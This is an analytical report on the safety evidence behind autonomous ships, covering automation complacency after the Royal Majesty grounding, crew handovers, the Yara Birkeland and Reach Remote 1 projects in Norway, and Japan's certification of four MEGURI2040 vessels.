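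A single fault can defeat both the software and the officer, just as a shared cause can stop two engines at once. Suppose 5% of dangerous failures also corrupt what the officer sees, and the officer misses all of these but catches 99% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then about 6%. To meet the target, the software could fail only once in about 60 ship-years, and its developer would need nearly 180 failure-free ship-years instead of 30. Training the officer to be more alert would hardly change this, but giving the officer a separate source of position might.

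The NTSB also concluded that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. If officers check less as a system proves reliable, better software may not make a ship safer. Suppose the software improves from one dangerous failure in 10 ship-years to one in 100, while the share of failures the officer misses rises from 1% to 10%. The accident rate stays at one in 1,000 ship-years. If the officer misses 20%, the accident rate doubles.

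One grounding cannot show how large this effect is. Investigators studied the voyage because the crew missed the failure, and nobody counted the failures that crews on other ships noticed. The NTSB says only that the officers "may have believed" the second source unnecessary, and it also blames the equipment's design and the cruise line's training, which consisted of a few weeks on the job with no simulator. But the manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system could lose interest, and had suggested there that automating the supervision be the next stage of development.

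The NTSB recommended something similar, namely systems that compare positions from several independent receivers and sound an alarm until somebody silences it. Comparing two positions is simple enough to test thoroughly, and the check doesn't depend on a person staying alert. It would have caught this failure but would not help with a misjudged crossing in traffic.

### Taking over in time

An officer who notices a failure still has to respond, but has more time than a driver would. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each take 12 minutes to close a gap of six nautical miles, whereas a driver may have only seconds. But an officer who has not been following the traffic has to spend some of those minutes working out which ships matter and what the software was doing.

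Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of people working with autonomous ships, published between 2015 and March 2025. They found that unsafe human actions occur mainly during handovers and emergencies. A supervisor can take over unnecessarily, fail to take over when needed, or take over at the wrong moment. Many of the studies concern operators ashore, who lack the view from the bridge and the feel of the ship's motion, so the results may understate how well an officer aboard would perform.

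An officer who takes over can also make mistakes. One hazard analysis in the review found about 51% more scenarios for decision errors under manual remote control than under supervision. The analysis counted scenarios rather than how often people make errors in them, but it suggests that a catch rate should include only failures that the officer both noticed and handled correctly. If officers notice 99% of failures and handle 95% of those correctly, the catch rate is 94%, and the software has to be about six times as reliable as it would if they handled every failure they noticed correctly.

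Telling officers to be suspicious may not be enough. In a simulator study that Zhang and colleagues cite, 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators said they had only slight trust in the system. Many of them still trusted it in the first simulations after the researchers had compromised it, partly because instructors had set up the equipment and trainees rarely questioned it. Officers who join a ship with a type-approved system might well treat it the same way.

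Designers hope to help by making the software more transparent, for instance by displaying which collision rule it is applying, its confidence level and the alternative actions available. According to the review, explanations have so far improved people's understanding more consistently than their trust. Extra layers of information also add to the workload, so they do not always make people more aware of the situation. But operators in simulations responded faster to warnings shown directly on the main sea chart.

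Transparency would have helped on the Royal Majesty, where the main display did not state that the position was an estimate. It is less useful when the software is wrong but shows no uncertainty. If the software has failed to detect a fishing boat, its explanation of a manoeuvre can be clear and accurately describe its reasoning but still leave out the boat.

Zhang and colleagues report that evidence from ships in operation is still limited, and that many of the proposed displays exist only as prototypes or simulations. They call for trials at several sites to measure how promptly operators take over and how often they make unsafe decisions. The 99% in the calculation is a guess until such measurements are available.

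### Accidents blamed on human error

Supporters of autonomous ships often blame accidents on human error, and Zhang and colleagues repeat an estimate that it accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions. If human error were all that mattered, keeping an officer as the fallback would be unlikely to make a ship safer.

Porathe and colleagues (2018) reply in *At least as safe as manned shipping?* that the figure leaves out the accidents that crews prevent. Investigators write a report when a ship runs aground, but they usually have nothing to investigate when an officer notices a faulty compass and corrects the course. Are Jørgensen of DNV also says that people often cause incidents but can stop small ones from becoming catastrophes.

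Suppose that in 10,000 ship-years there are ten serious accidents, and that human error causes nine of them. Removing the crews would prevent those nine. But if crews also prevent one accident per 100 ship-years, removing them would add 100, plus any caused by the software that replaced them. The 90% figure would be correct, but ships without crews would have at least ten times as many accidents. The percentage is therefore not enough to determine whether crews make ships safer overall, because that also depends on how many accidents crews prevent, which nobody knows.

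The label "human error" is also rather loose. The Royal Majesty accident would normally count as human error, and the ship's second officer did ignore plain warnings. But the accident also depended on a loose cable, an unconnected alarm and two manufacturers' different assumptions about invalid data. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35% and poor equipment design to a third. Automation can remove some of these errors, but it can also add new equipment that officers misunderstand.

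The statistic does support giving officers better help. An analysis of 513 collisions in Zhang and colleagues' review found that breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor, and software that watches for such breaches could catch some of them. The officer would then navigate, with the software as the fallback. Navigating keeps the officer busy, which avoids much of the boredom of supervision, and the software is useful even if it catches only some mistakes. This arrangement needs far less evidence than letting the software steer, as long as officers do not start to rely on the warnings instead of keeping a lookout.

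## Yara Birkeland and Reach Remote: two routes to an uncrewed ship

Navigation software is easier to approve when there is an officer on the bridge, but an owner who wants an uncrewed ship eventually has to remove the officer. Two Norwegian companies have approached this differently. Yara put a crew on its container ship, Yara Birkeland, and planned to move the crew's jobs ashore or into software one by one. Reach Subsea, which surveys and inspects equipment on the seabed, ordered a vessel that works without a crew and at first had people watch it from another ship. Yara Birkeland entered service in 2022 and still had people aboard in June 2026. Reach Remote 1 began work in April 2025 and was sailing alone six months later.

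Kongsberg Maritime supplied the technology for both vessels, and both needed approval from the Norwegian Maritime Authority, so a difference in supplier or regulator cannot explain why only one still carries a crew.

### Yara Birkeland's changing timetable

Yara makes fertiliser. It ordered the ship to carry containers from its factory at Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, 11 nautical miles away, and so replace up to 40,000 truck journeys a year. The ship is electric, 80 metres long and has room for 120 standard containers. Its timetable changed several times:

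- **May 2017:** Kongsberg Maritime said the ship would start with a crew in the second half of 2018, move to remote operation in 2019 and be capable of fully autonomous operation from 2020.
- **Later in 2017:** the parent company, Kongsberg, put the first tests back to early 2019 but kept the 2020 date.
- **By early 2020:** the partners expected to complete the ship that year and make it fully autonomous by 2022, according to Maritime Business World.
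- **May 2020:** Yara paused the project.
- **November 2021:** the ship made its maiden voyage, and Kongsberg announced a two-year test period, after which the ship would be certified as autonomous.
- **Spring 2022:** the ship began commercial service with a crew.
- **March 2023:** it made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision.
- **Autumn 2023:** the project manager hoped to make it autonomous within two years, as Maritimedanmark.dk's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning* reported.
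- **April 2024:** Yara (2024) expected the trial to be close to completion by early 2026.

In May 2017, the Yara Birkeland was expected to take at least two and a half years to reach fully autonomous operation, but seven years later its trial was still due to run for nearly two more years.

The first delays had little to do with reliability. Yara blamed the pandemic for the pause, in a statement quoted in MarineLink's *Yara Birkeland Project Paused Due to COVID-19*. Splash247's *Yara Birkeland tipped to launch late next year* attributed it instead to the difficulty of automating the work on land, from packing the fertiliser to loading the containers. "We underestimated the complexity," Yara's chief executive conceded. The delays since 2022 are more informative about reliability, because by then the ship was sailing its route several times a week.

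### What the ship could do by itself

Yara described the state of each function in April 2024:

| Function | State in April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Leaving the quay, crossing and docking | Automatic, with a navigator aboard watching |
| Mooring | Done by hand, with robotic arms under test |
| Noticing other ships, obstacles and weather, and deciding how to respond | Tests about to start |

The "fully autonomous" voyage of March 2023 therefore took place more than a year before Yara began testing the system meant to detect other ships and respond to them. The ship could follow its route and dock, but the navigator presumably still kept lookout.

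Kongsberg's publicity is more flattering than Yara's account. In *Plain sailing for Yara Birkeland*, Aasen writes that robot arms moor and unmoor the ship autonomously, and puts the ship at "level four, the current maximum" on the autonomy scale. The two accounts seem to date from about the same time, since both give a crew of three that would soon fall to two. Yara's is easier to believe, because a company has little reason to invent shortcomings in its own ship. Aasen may have been describing what the ship was designed to do.

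### What 175 voyages can show

By April 2024 the Yara Birkeland had completed 175 voyages. Even if none involved an accident, the zero-failure bound shows with 95% confidence only that the accident rate was below about 1.7% per voyage. At a rate of 1.7%, the expected number of accidents over the ship's two years in service would be about three, or one every eight months.

The 175 voyages carried 21,826 containers, or about 125 each, which is more than the ship can hold. Yara may therefore be counting each round trip as one voyage. If so, the ship made 350 crossings, and the limit falls to about 0.9% per crossing but stays the same per year.

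This record also reflects the combined performance of the ship and its crew. Yara does not say how many of the voyages were autonomous or how often the navigator took over. If 50 were autonomous and the navigator never had to step in, the upper limit on the software's own failure rate would be about 6% per voyage.

There is much more evidence for automatic crossing and docking on other vessels. According to Ship Technology, Kongsberg's technology has completed more than 20,000 automated crossings on a Norwegian ferry route. If none of those had ended in an accident, the upper limit on the accident rate would be about one in 6,700 crossings. The ferries are different vessels on a different route, so their record does not apply directly to Yara Birkeland. Still, a ferry that docks many times a day produces evidence far faster than a ship that sails two or three times a week. No comparable evidence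 was available for Yara Birkeland's mooring arms or its system for detecting other ships.

### Moving the chief engineer ashore

Kongsberg planned to remove the crew role by role. According to Aasen, Yara Birkeland started with a crew of five and was down to three. The chief engineer (some accounts say the electrician or the technician) would leave the ship next and work from a remote operations centre in Horten. Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, runs the centre. Massterly also handles Marit and Therese, two electric vessels that carry goods across the Oslofjord for the grocery distributor ASKO. A Kongsberg engineer told Ship Technology in 2024 that the ASKO crew had fallen from six to three in a year and a half.

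The engineer's job moved ashore first because much of it is monitoring, which is easy to do remotely. Electric ships probably make this move easier still, since they have no fuel filters to clog. Navigation is harder to move ashore. Kjeldstad, Kufoalor and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the existing watchkeeping regulations as a baseline for developing functional requirements*, studied lookout and navigation because they assumed these would be the hardest jobs to do from shore or by machine.

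In 2024 DNV approved the idea in principle, and Kongsberg Maritime expected full approval later that year, after a summer of tests. The engineer ashore would see a combined view of all three ships and switch to a "high attention mode" if one had a problem. The master and navigator would stay aboard, in touch by radio and camera.

Approval took longer than that and came in stages. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* gives the dates:

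1. In July 2025 the project received approval to run one ship's engineering from shore.
2. In October 2025 one operator could handle two ships.
3. In February 2026 Massterly finished its internal tests and began a trial with three ships, all with bridge crews still aboard.

Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that three ships were sailing without a chief engineer by June 2026. Moving that one role ashore had taken about two years from approval in principle, and everyone had expected it to be the easiest role to move.

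It makes sense to add ships one at a time, because the time an engineer spends facing several problems at once grows faster than the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs the engineer's full attention 1% of the time, at random. In a year of continuous sailing, an engineer with two ships will face two problems at once for a total of about 53 minutes. With three ships, the total time with at least two problems is about 2.6 hours. If each ship needs full attention 5% of the time, the totals are 22 hours and 64 hours. A network fault or a bad software update could also affect every ship at once. Krogness describes handing ships over to another crew ashore when several need help together, but this requires a second crew to be available.

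Moving the engineer ashore is also a limited test of uncrewed operation, because people remain aboard. DNV's guidance, excerpted by GlobalSpec, distinguishes a remote engineering watch with people aboard to help from one with nobody aboard. The three ships seem to fit the first description. If an alarm goes off, the engineer in Horten can ask the navigator to go and look. A good record under this arrangement is weak evidence of how the ship would perform with nobody aboard, so removing the last two people will need more new evidence than removing the third did.

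It would also save more money. If three ships each carry a master, a navigator and a chief engineer, nine people are on duty. With one engineer ashore for all three ships, the total falls to seven. If one master and one navigator ashore could also handle all three, it would fall to three. But if each ship still needed its own master and navigator ashore, the total would stay at seven, and the owner would have paid for the equipment without saving another job. Remote control alone is therefore not enough for the cargo ships. Håvard Nordahl, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF Ocean, told Krogness that ships have to become more independent so that one crew can oversee several of them.

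The next goal is approval to move the navigator ashore, followed by the captain. In late May 2026, the partners demonstrated in the Oslofjord how people ashore could manage several vessels as one fleet. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026) says the demonstration included an autonomous voyage monitored by remote operators. Marit still had two people aboard then who could take control while the project waited for final approval.

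### Regulation or unfinished technology?

In April 2024, the Yara Birkeland would have needed people aboard to handle its mooring lines even if the authority had let it sail without a crew. Its system for detecting other ships was also untested, although people ashore could have kept a lookout through cameras. These details come from the same article in which Yara said the ship carried a crew of three "owing to regulatory issues", and they undermine that explanation.

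In that article, Knut Midtsian, who managed the project's interfaces for Yara, said that robust technical solutions had taken longer than expected and that the regulatory side was hard because no regulations existed. He said the developer has to produce the technical solution first, then document its robustness and reliability to the authorities before it can be approved. By his account, a large part of the "regulatory issues" was the work of showing that the ship was reliable.

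Kongsberg's An-Magritt Ryste told Ship Technology that shipping's conservatism was the main cause of delay, but that the company was "not going to put it all on the regulators". This admission deserves some weight, because a supplier that is years late has a reason to blame the regulators.

The Norwegian Maritime Authority (Sjøfartsdirektoratet) does not seem to have explained publicly why Yara Birkeland has to keep a crew. The closest it has come is a general circular, *RSV 12-2020* (2020), which sets out how a developer can get approval for uncrewed or partly uncrewed operation. An independent party has to verify that the ship is at least as safe as a conventional one, and the ship needs a "minimum-risk condition", a safe state (such as being stopped or anchored) that it can enter when it cannot continue. Kjeldstad and colleagues explain that the developer also has to describe how the ship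 will carry out every function that the manning and watchkeeping regulations give to the crew.

Norwegian law did not rule out the uncrewed ship Yara wanted. Norway had a procedure for approving such ships from August 2020, before Yara Birkeland had carried any containers, and has since used that procedure or something like it. Kjeldstad and colleagues mention that the company Maritime Robotics announced in March 2023 that it had the authority's approval to operate an uncrewed vessel in freight service.

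Kjeldstad and colleagues complain, however, that the process can be slow and expensive, and that a developer cannot tell beforehand whether it will end in approval or what the authority will finally require. One of them works for Maritime Robotics, which has to go through this process, so the complaint is not impartial, but their examples support it. They compared Norway's watchkeeping regulation with DNV's guidelines, a British code of practice and studies based partly on interviews with seafarers. The regulation covered every lookout and navigation task in the other sources, but it often lacks a standard for how well each task must be done.

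A qualified officer is assumed to see well enough, but a camera's required performance has to be stated as a number, which the developer must work out from other rules, such as the distance at which the COLREGs require a ship's lights to be visible. Some skills are harder to specify. Nobody has a specification for "ship sense", the feel for how a vessel is moving and responding, which experienced seafarers told researchers they feared losing if they had to work from shore.

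The regulation also requires the navigational watch to be on the bridge, and Kjeldstad and colleagues say this requirement would have to change. It does not apply to the engineer, which may be another reason why the engineer was removed from the ship first.

Unfinished technology is therefore enough to explain why the ship still had a crew in 2024. Nordahl calls both the technology and the regulations immature, and without published results from the mooring arms or the lookout system, an outsider cannot tell which is the bigger reason for keeping a crew in 2026.

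### Reach Remote 1 sails alone

Reach Subsea ordered its first two uncrewed vessels in April 2022. Each is 24 metres long and carries a remotely operated underwater vehicle for work on the seabed. At the start, it was not clear that the project would be easier to approve than Yara Birkeland. Taylor's *UT 5208 Reach* reports that one of the ship's designers called it "uncharted ground" and did not know how the IMO would treat such a vessel.

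According to Kongsberg Maritime, the plan was for Massterly to control Reach Remote 1 from Horten during pilot operations, with more remote and autonomous functions added gradually. Commercial work began in April 2025, with operators ashore controlling the vessel and a support vessel nearby so that people could watch it. The Norwegian Maritime Authority then issued a permit for it to work entirely by remote control without the support vessel, and on 11 October it left alone for Shell's Ormen Lange gas field. Reach Subsea's stock exchange notice, *Reach Remote 1* (2025), says that DNV gave technical validation and that the permit begins the final phase towards full certification, so the vessel was not yet fully certified.

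A support vessel is a useful way to supervise a trial when nobody sails aboard, as with Defiant. Reach Remote 1 operated without a crew from its first day of commercial work, so its record is direct evidence about uncrewed operation. Yara Birkeland's voyages provide only indirect evidence, because its crew could deal with small problems before anyone counted them as failures.

The record was short, however. Six months without a serious accident would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about six a year. Reach's chief operating officer said that his people had "proved" a level of safety equal to or better than that of crewed vessels, but they cannot have proved it from the operating record. The approval must have rested mostly on engineering judgement, including the "extensive reporting and risk assessments" that, according to a later article by Kongsberg Maritime, the authority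 demanded. In *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026), Bjørg Mathisen Døving, the vice-president in charge of the vessels, says that the company had to convince the authorities that its control was as good as or better than on crewed vessels. The public accounts of the permit come mainly from the companies that sell or operate the vessel, and they do not include the risk assessments.

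In its first year, Reach Remote 1 surveyed a gas reservoir for Shell and worked for Equinor and TotalEnergies. Most of the work was surveying and inspection without touching anything, although Reach tried some intervention work in pilot phases. Døving told Kongsberg Maritime that seagulls had nested on the vessel's Starlink antennas and occasionally disrupted its connection. Few risk assessments would have included this hazard, which is a good reason to spend six months operating with a support vessel.

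In March 2026 Reach won two more contracts from Equinor, and Marine Technology News' *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations* (2026) reported that Equinor's work would take up most of the vessel's capacity from April to September. Before those awards, the vessel had also worked inside the safety zones around offshore installations, according to Baird Maritime's *Reach Subsea awarded two contracts for uncrewed vessel operations in Norway*. An accident there could do far more damage than one in open water, so this access suggests that the installations' operators were also satisfied with the vessel.

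### Why approval was easier for Reach Remote

The two vessels differ in most of the ways that matter to an approver:

| | Yara Birkeland | Reach Remote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 80 metres | 24 metres |
| Task | Carrying containers between two quays | Surveying and inspecting the seabed |
| Waters | A busy coastal route | Mostly offshore |
| Who navigates | Software, with a navigator aboard | People ashore |
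| Trial arrangement | Crew aboard | Nobody aboard, support vessel nearby |

Size affects how much harm a failure can do. A ship 3.3 times as long, with the same proportions, weighs about 37 times as much, so at the same speed it hits a quay or another boat with about 37 times the energy. An authority that requires evidence in proportion to the possible harm can reasonably require less for the smaller vessel.

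How often a vessel has to do something difficult depends on its task. Yara Birkeland docks and moors at both ends of a one-hour crossing. Reach's second vessel has completed a 26-day operation offshore, during which Yara Birkeland would have made about nine voyages. Reach can have people waiting on the quay at the start and end of a campaign, whereas Yara needs robotic arms, or people at both quays, for every voyage. Reach Remote 1 also works mostly in open water, where it can usually drift safely if it loses its connection.

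**Control** is probably the most important difference. Qualified people in a room on land keep the lookout and apply the COLREGs, so Reach did not have to show that software could do either. It had to show that these people could see well enough through the cameras, that the connection was good enough, and that the vessel would be safe without it. These things are hard to show, but engineers can test a camera or deliberately cut a connection as often as they like, whereas they cannot test navigation software in every encounter it might face.

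As long as people ashore steer each vessel, the owner saves less on navigators than on berths and fuel. Reach can accept this because its small vessel replaces a much larger one. Krogness gives reductions of 90% in emissions and 75% in crew. Yara Birkeland has to carry its containers with or without a crew, so its owner cannot shrink the ship in the same way.

The owners also faced different financial pressures while they waited. Until the permit arrived, Reach was paying for a support vessel and its crew on top of its own operators, and could not make its full savings. Yara said it already saved money on every container the ship carried, even with three people aboard. Saving two more wages would help but was not urgent, so cost may also explain part of the difference in how quickly the two projects moved.

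Two projects are too few to show how much each difference contributed. A useful test would be a small cargo vessel under remote control, or a ship of Yara Birkeland's size steered from shore and moored by people on the quays. Quick approval of the larger ship by the authority would suggest that navigation software is the main obstacle, while a refusal would suggest that size and location are.

Reach's attempts to work abroad give clearer evidence about the role of law. Its second vessel travelled to Australia aboard a cargo ship, joined the Australian register and began work in December 2025 after acceptance tests for the client. Reach is still waiting to use Reach Remote 1 in British waters, and is discussing with the British authorities how the vessel could operate there. The sea, the vessel and its operators would be much the same as on the Norwegian side of the North Sea, so most of the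 technical evidence from Norway should apply in Britain. The obstacle here does seem to be law, or at least one government's willingness to accept another's judgement. Seven countries around the North Sea and beyond, including Britain and Norway, have signed a memorandum to create a common path to approval.

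## Japan's four certified ships: approval within stated conditions

Norway approved Reach Remote 1 as an individual project, whereas Japan wrote general inspection standards for autonomous navigation systems. Japan finished the standards in June 2025 and had certified four ships under them by March 2026. The ships carry passengers or cargo on regular routes. The standards assume that seafarers are aboard and can take over, although the ships' sponsor compares their autonomy to that of a driverless taxi.

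### The MEGURI2040 project

The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese philanthropic organisation, launched and funds the MEGURI2040 project. Coastal ships carry about 40% of Japan's domestic freight, and their crews are ageing and hard to replace. The project is meant to ease the crew shortage, prevent accidents caused by human error and keep ferries running to remote islands. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) gives the target as autonomous navigation for half of domestic shipping by 2040. In August, the Nippon Foundation (2026) described a much more ambitious goal of making half of the coastal fleet "crewless".

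In the first stage, six ships made demonstration voyages between January and March 2022. One crossed the crowded waters of Tokyo Bay, and another sailed about 750 kilometres in more than 18 hours. These voyages showed capability. The second stage, which involves 53 companies, aimed to put four ships into commercial service:

| Ship | Type and length | Route | Passed the ministry's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
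| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger and car ferry, 66 metres | Shin-Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | 5 December 2025 |
| Genbu | Container ship, 135 metres | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | 28 January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Ship for trucks and trailers, 174 metres | Kushiro to Hitachi | 9 February 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship, 97 metres | Kobe to Nagoya | 25 March 2026 |

Genbu was designed for the project, and the other three are existing ships with added equipment. None of the routes is especially easy. The ferry, which can carry 500 passengers, passes between islands and reefs, and Hokuren Maru No. 2 encounters fishing boats and thick fog.

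### What ClassNK and the ministry certified

The classification society ClassNK examined both new components and whole ships. Its "technology qualification" is for equipment that existing rules don't cover. ClassNK (2025) issued the first one for ARS, a program that predicts the movements of nearby ships and plans how to avoid collisions and groundings. ClassNK identified what was new about the program, assessed the risks, reviewed simulation tests and confirmed that the core functions met its requirements. Orca AI (2026) announced a similar qualification for the cameras and image recognition it supplied to the Genbu project. Neither announcement gives a failure rate.

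For a whole ship, ClassNK awards a notation, an entry in the ship's classification that records a special capability. Genbu received "AUTO-Nav2(All)". "All" means that the approval covers every phase of a voyage, from berth to berth. Yamada (2026), in *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040*, explains the number:

- **1:** the system supports people, who make the decisions.
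- **2:** the system operates under certain conditions while people monitor it.
- **3:** human intervention is basically unnecessary.

ClassNK approved Genbu's system for the entire voyage, but only with people monitoring it. ClassNK (2026) says the notation lets the ship demonstrate the reliability of its navigation technology to outsiders. Because the approval requires monitoring, the notation supports a claim about the system and its human monitors together.

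The legal approval comes from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT). Midorikawa (2026), in *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, sets out the ministry's four inspections:

1. At the design stage, inspectors review the intended operation, the risk assessment and simulation results.
2. Before installation, they check the equipment and how its parts work together.
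3. They inspect the system aboard the ship.
4. They survey it in operation at sea.

After the third step, the ship can sail as an "initial MASS", on which people still have to intervene in every task the system is meant to perform. It becomes a certified autonomous ship only after the fourth step.

This supervised stage can be short. The ferry passed its two rounds of inspection in July and December 2025, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). If it had made 1,000 crossings in those five months without a dangerous failure, the zero-failure bound would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 330 crossings, with 95% confidence. The approval must have rested mainly on simulation and expert judgement.

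### How captains judged the software

Each developer had to run its collision-avoidance program, or "planner", through 84 basic encounters, 17 with one other ship and 67 with two. The planner then faced harder situations, such as shallow water, a group of fishing boats or a ship that moves unexpectedly, along with scenarios based on past accidents and on recorded traffic in the waters where its own ship would operate.

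*Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes how the Japan Ship Technology Research Association organised the marking. A fast simulator produced 13 measurements for each run, including the smallest distance between ships and the rate of turn. Several independent experts, including experienced captains, then watched an animation. If they couldn't decide from that, they replayed the encounter in a simulator with a view from the bridge.

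A planner failed if it broke the rules or manoeuvred dangerously. Trying to pass between two oncoming ships counted as a failure, as did crossing directly behind a fishing boat that might be trawling. The experts who judged the runs had to have handled the same type of ship in the sea area concerned. Using experts is a practical way to deal with the vagueness of the COLREGs, since an experienced captain can judge "ample time" without a formula, but it also makes the result depend on who is judging. The developers asked the organisers to avoid situations in which experts gave different opinions on the same run.

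Kokubun's schedule lists eight planners for the four ships. All eight passed between August 2025 and March 2026, but the schedule doesn't show how many attempts each needed. A developer could correct a failed planner and resubmit it, as with DNV's 55 encounters.

The fast simulator also assumed complete and accurate sensor data, so it tested only the planner's decisions. Because the inspectors checked the sensors separately, the sea survey was especially important as a test of the planner and sensors together.

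### When the crew have to take over

The ministry's standards (MLIT, *自動運航船の安全基準・検査方法*, 2025) state that the navigation system and the crew together meet the functional requirements. The applicant must define who does what and under which conditions the system may operate. These conditions can include channel width, distance from shore, weather and traffic density. The Foundation's announcements name the ships' routes but do not give these conditions.

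The crew must be able to override the system at any time with a quick, simple action. If the ship leaves the system's operating conditions, or seems about to, the system must sound an alarm and hand control to the crew. The applicant must specify how long a handover takes and to what extent the system can still avoid a collision in the meantime. The risk assessment must cover the case where a crew member is asleep or ill when the alarm sounds.

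Itoh (2026), in *Methods and Concepts for Risk Assessment of Autonomous Ships*, calculates, as an illustration, the risk of a mistake during an emergency takeover near a quay. The assessors first put the frequency at once per ship-year, which makes the risk too high. They then assume better training and reduce the frequency to once in ten ship-years, which makes the risk tolerable if nobody can reasonably reduce it further. This tenfold improvement is an estimate and, like the officer's 99% catch rate, needs its own evidence. Itoh warns assessors not to overestimate what safeguards achieve.

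Staff at two shore centres, one in Nishinomiya and one in a trailer, can monitor the ships and their engines and help plan routes. In March 2026 the Nishinomiya centre supported Genbu and the ferry at the same time. But if the connection fails for long enough to create an unacceptable risk, the people aboard must be able to do all the necessary deck and engine work themselves. Unlike Reach Remote 1's operators, the staff ashore assist a crew that could manage without them.

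That crew is still large, with eight or nine people on Genbu. Crew Mirror's *Olympia Dream Seto* lists a crew of ten for the ferry. The ministry's committee did not set out to change crew sizes. The minutes of its second meeting, MLIT's *第2回自動運航船検討会（議事概要）* (2024), show that officials removed the phrase "consideration of manning arrangements" from the agenda after an objection that it might seem to presume smaller crews. The certificates therefore do not show that the ships can sail with fewer people.

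A fire drill aboard Genbu in October 2025 tested a smaller crew more directly. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that six people had ten minutes to respond to a simulated engine-room fire and complete the steps for flooding the room with carbon dioxide. They took just under seven and a half minutes in each of two attempts.

In a third drill, the first engineer was "injured" and out of contact. The response took 11 minutes and 32 seconds, and no roll call appears in the log before the simulated release of the gas, which can kill anyone still in the room. Better navigation software would not have helped with these problems, which Sakurai attributes to a shortage of people and confusion over command. Sakurai suggests that equipment may have to prevent such errors.

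### What an operational rate of 96% measures

The developers of Hokuren Maru No. 2's system reported an "average operational rate" of 96% from its first tests in October 2023. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) repeats the figure without explaining what the developers counted or what happened in the other 4%. The figure probably means that the system was in control for 96% of the time or distance in the test area. On a one-way passage of about 800 kilometres, 4% of the distance would be about 32 kilometres. The crew might have steered that distance because of a planned equipment check, because the weather exceeded the system's limits or because the software was heading for a fishing boat.

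On this reading, the figure measures the availability of the autonomous mode. Even its reliability remains unknown, because very different patterns of interruption give the same 96%:

| Average time between interruptions | Average length of an interruption | Chance of 24 hours without one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 15 minutes | 2% |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 37% |
| 24 days | 1 day | 96% |

(The last column assumes that interruptions occur at random at a constant rate.)

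The operational rate is an even poorer measure of safety. The Royal Majesty's autopilot steered the ship off course for about a day and a half, yet its operational rate would have been close to 100% until the ship hit the shoal. A cautious system that hands over control whenever fog makes its cameras unreliable will have a lower rate than a dangerous one that carries on.

The developers kept improving the system and added automatic speed control before further tests, but The Maritime Executive gives no later rate. A newer percentage would be of limited use without the number of handovers, the reason for each and how much time the crew had left to act.

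The ministry's standards should produce some of this information. The system has to record when it requests a handover and when the crew take over. Owners must also report certain defects even if no accident follows:

- The system behaves differently from its approved design.
- It fails within its operating conditions and does not ask the crew to take over.
- It does not notice that it has left those conditions.
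- It hands over too slowly.

These events are much better evidence about safety than the operational rate is, and there may be enough of them to count within a few years. The ministry can publish its findings when it considers this necessary, but the standards don't require it to publish every report.

### The comparison with Level 4 cars

The Nippon Foundation describes all four ships as equivalent to Level 4 on the automated driving scale published by the engineering society SAE. At Level 4, a car drives itself within stated conditions and can bring itself to a safe state without anyone responding. At Level 3, a person has to take over when asked, and at Level 2 the driver supervises all the time. The Foundation says it borrowed the car definition for convenience, because IMO was still discussing one for ships. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on Nippon.com, goes further,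 saying the ships are approved to operate "without any human pilots under certain conditions".

The approvals do not support this. ClassNK's notation for Genbu requires people to monitor the system, which sounds like Level 2, while the ministry's rules on handover resemble Level 3. Kyodo News' *Passenger ferry in western Japan to run autonomously in world 1st* (2025) reported more accurately that the ferry had begun operating "semi-autonomously".

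The evidence behind the Japanese approvals supports semi-autonomous operation, much like DNV's approval of HiNAS Control. The software may well complete many voyages without help, and the ministry's standards require measures to minimise the risk if a ship leaves its operating limits, but the approvals count the crew as part of what makes the ship safe. Waymo's cars, by contrast, have no driver to fall back on. Having a crew aboard doesn't by itself rule out Level 4, since a Level 4 car can also carry someone able to override it.

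### How narrow conditions reduce the evidence needed

Stated conditions make approval easier partly because they leave fewer situations to test. Suppose visibility, wind, traffic and channel width are each divided into five grades, giving 625 combinations. If the system is allowed to operate only in the two easiest grades of each, 16 combinations remain. Achieving 300 failure-free encounters in each combination would take 187,500 runs for the full range and 4,800 for the restricted one.

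An applicant can also leave a function out of the claim. MLIT's *第4回安全基準・検査WG（議事概要）* (2025), the minutes of the ministry's working group, records that a member asked whether inspectors would test the detection of floating debris. Officials replied that they would test it only if the system was supposed to detect debris, and not if people were going to keep watch for it. This is reasonable while there is a lookout aboard, but an owner who later wants to remove the lookout will have to supply evidence that the system can detect debris.

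Restrictions can also make the system itself safer. Suppose it has one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours in clear weather and one in 1,000 hours in fog, and the route is foggy 5% of the time. If the system is used in all weather, it has a dangerous failure about once in 17,000 hours. If the crew always take over in fog, it has one in 100,000 hours of use.

This depends on someone or something detecting the fog. If the system stays in control during a fifth of the foggy hours, its failure rate roughly doubles, to about one failure in 49,000 hours. The alarm that signals the limit of the operating conditions therefore needs its own evidence of reliability, which is presumably why the ministry wants to be told whenever the alarm fails.

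Approving a system only for narrow conditions mainly reduces the work of finding and testing different hazards. It doesn't reduce the number of failure-free hours needed to show a given failure rate, and only hours within the approved conditions count. If the crew may use the system for only half of each voyage, collecting those hours takes twice as many voyages.

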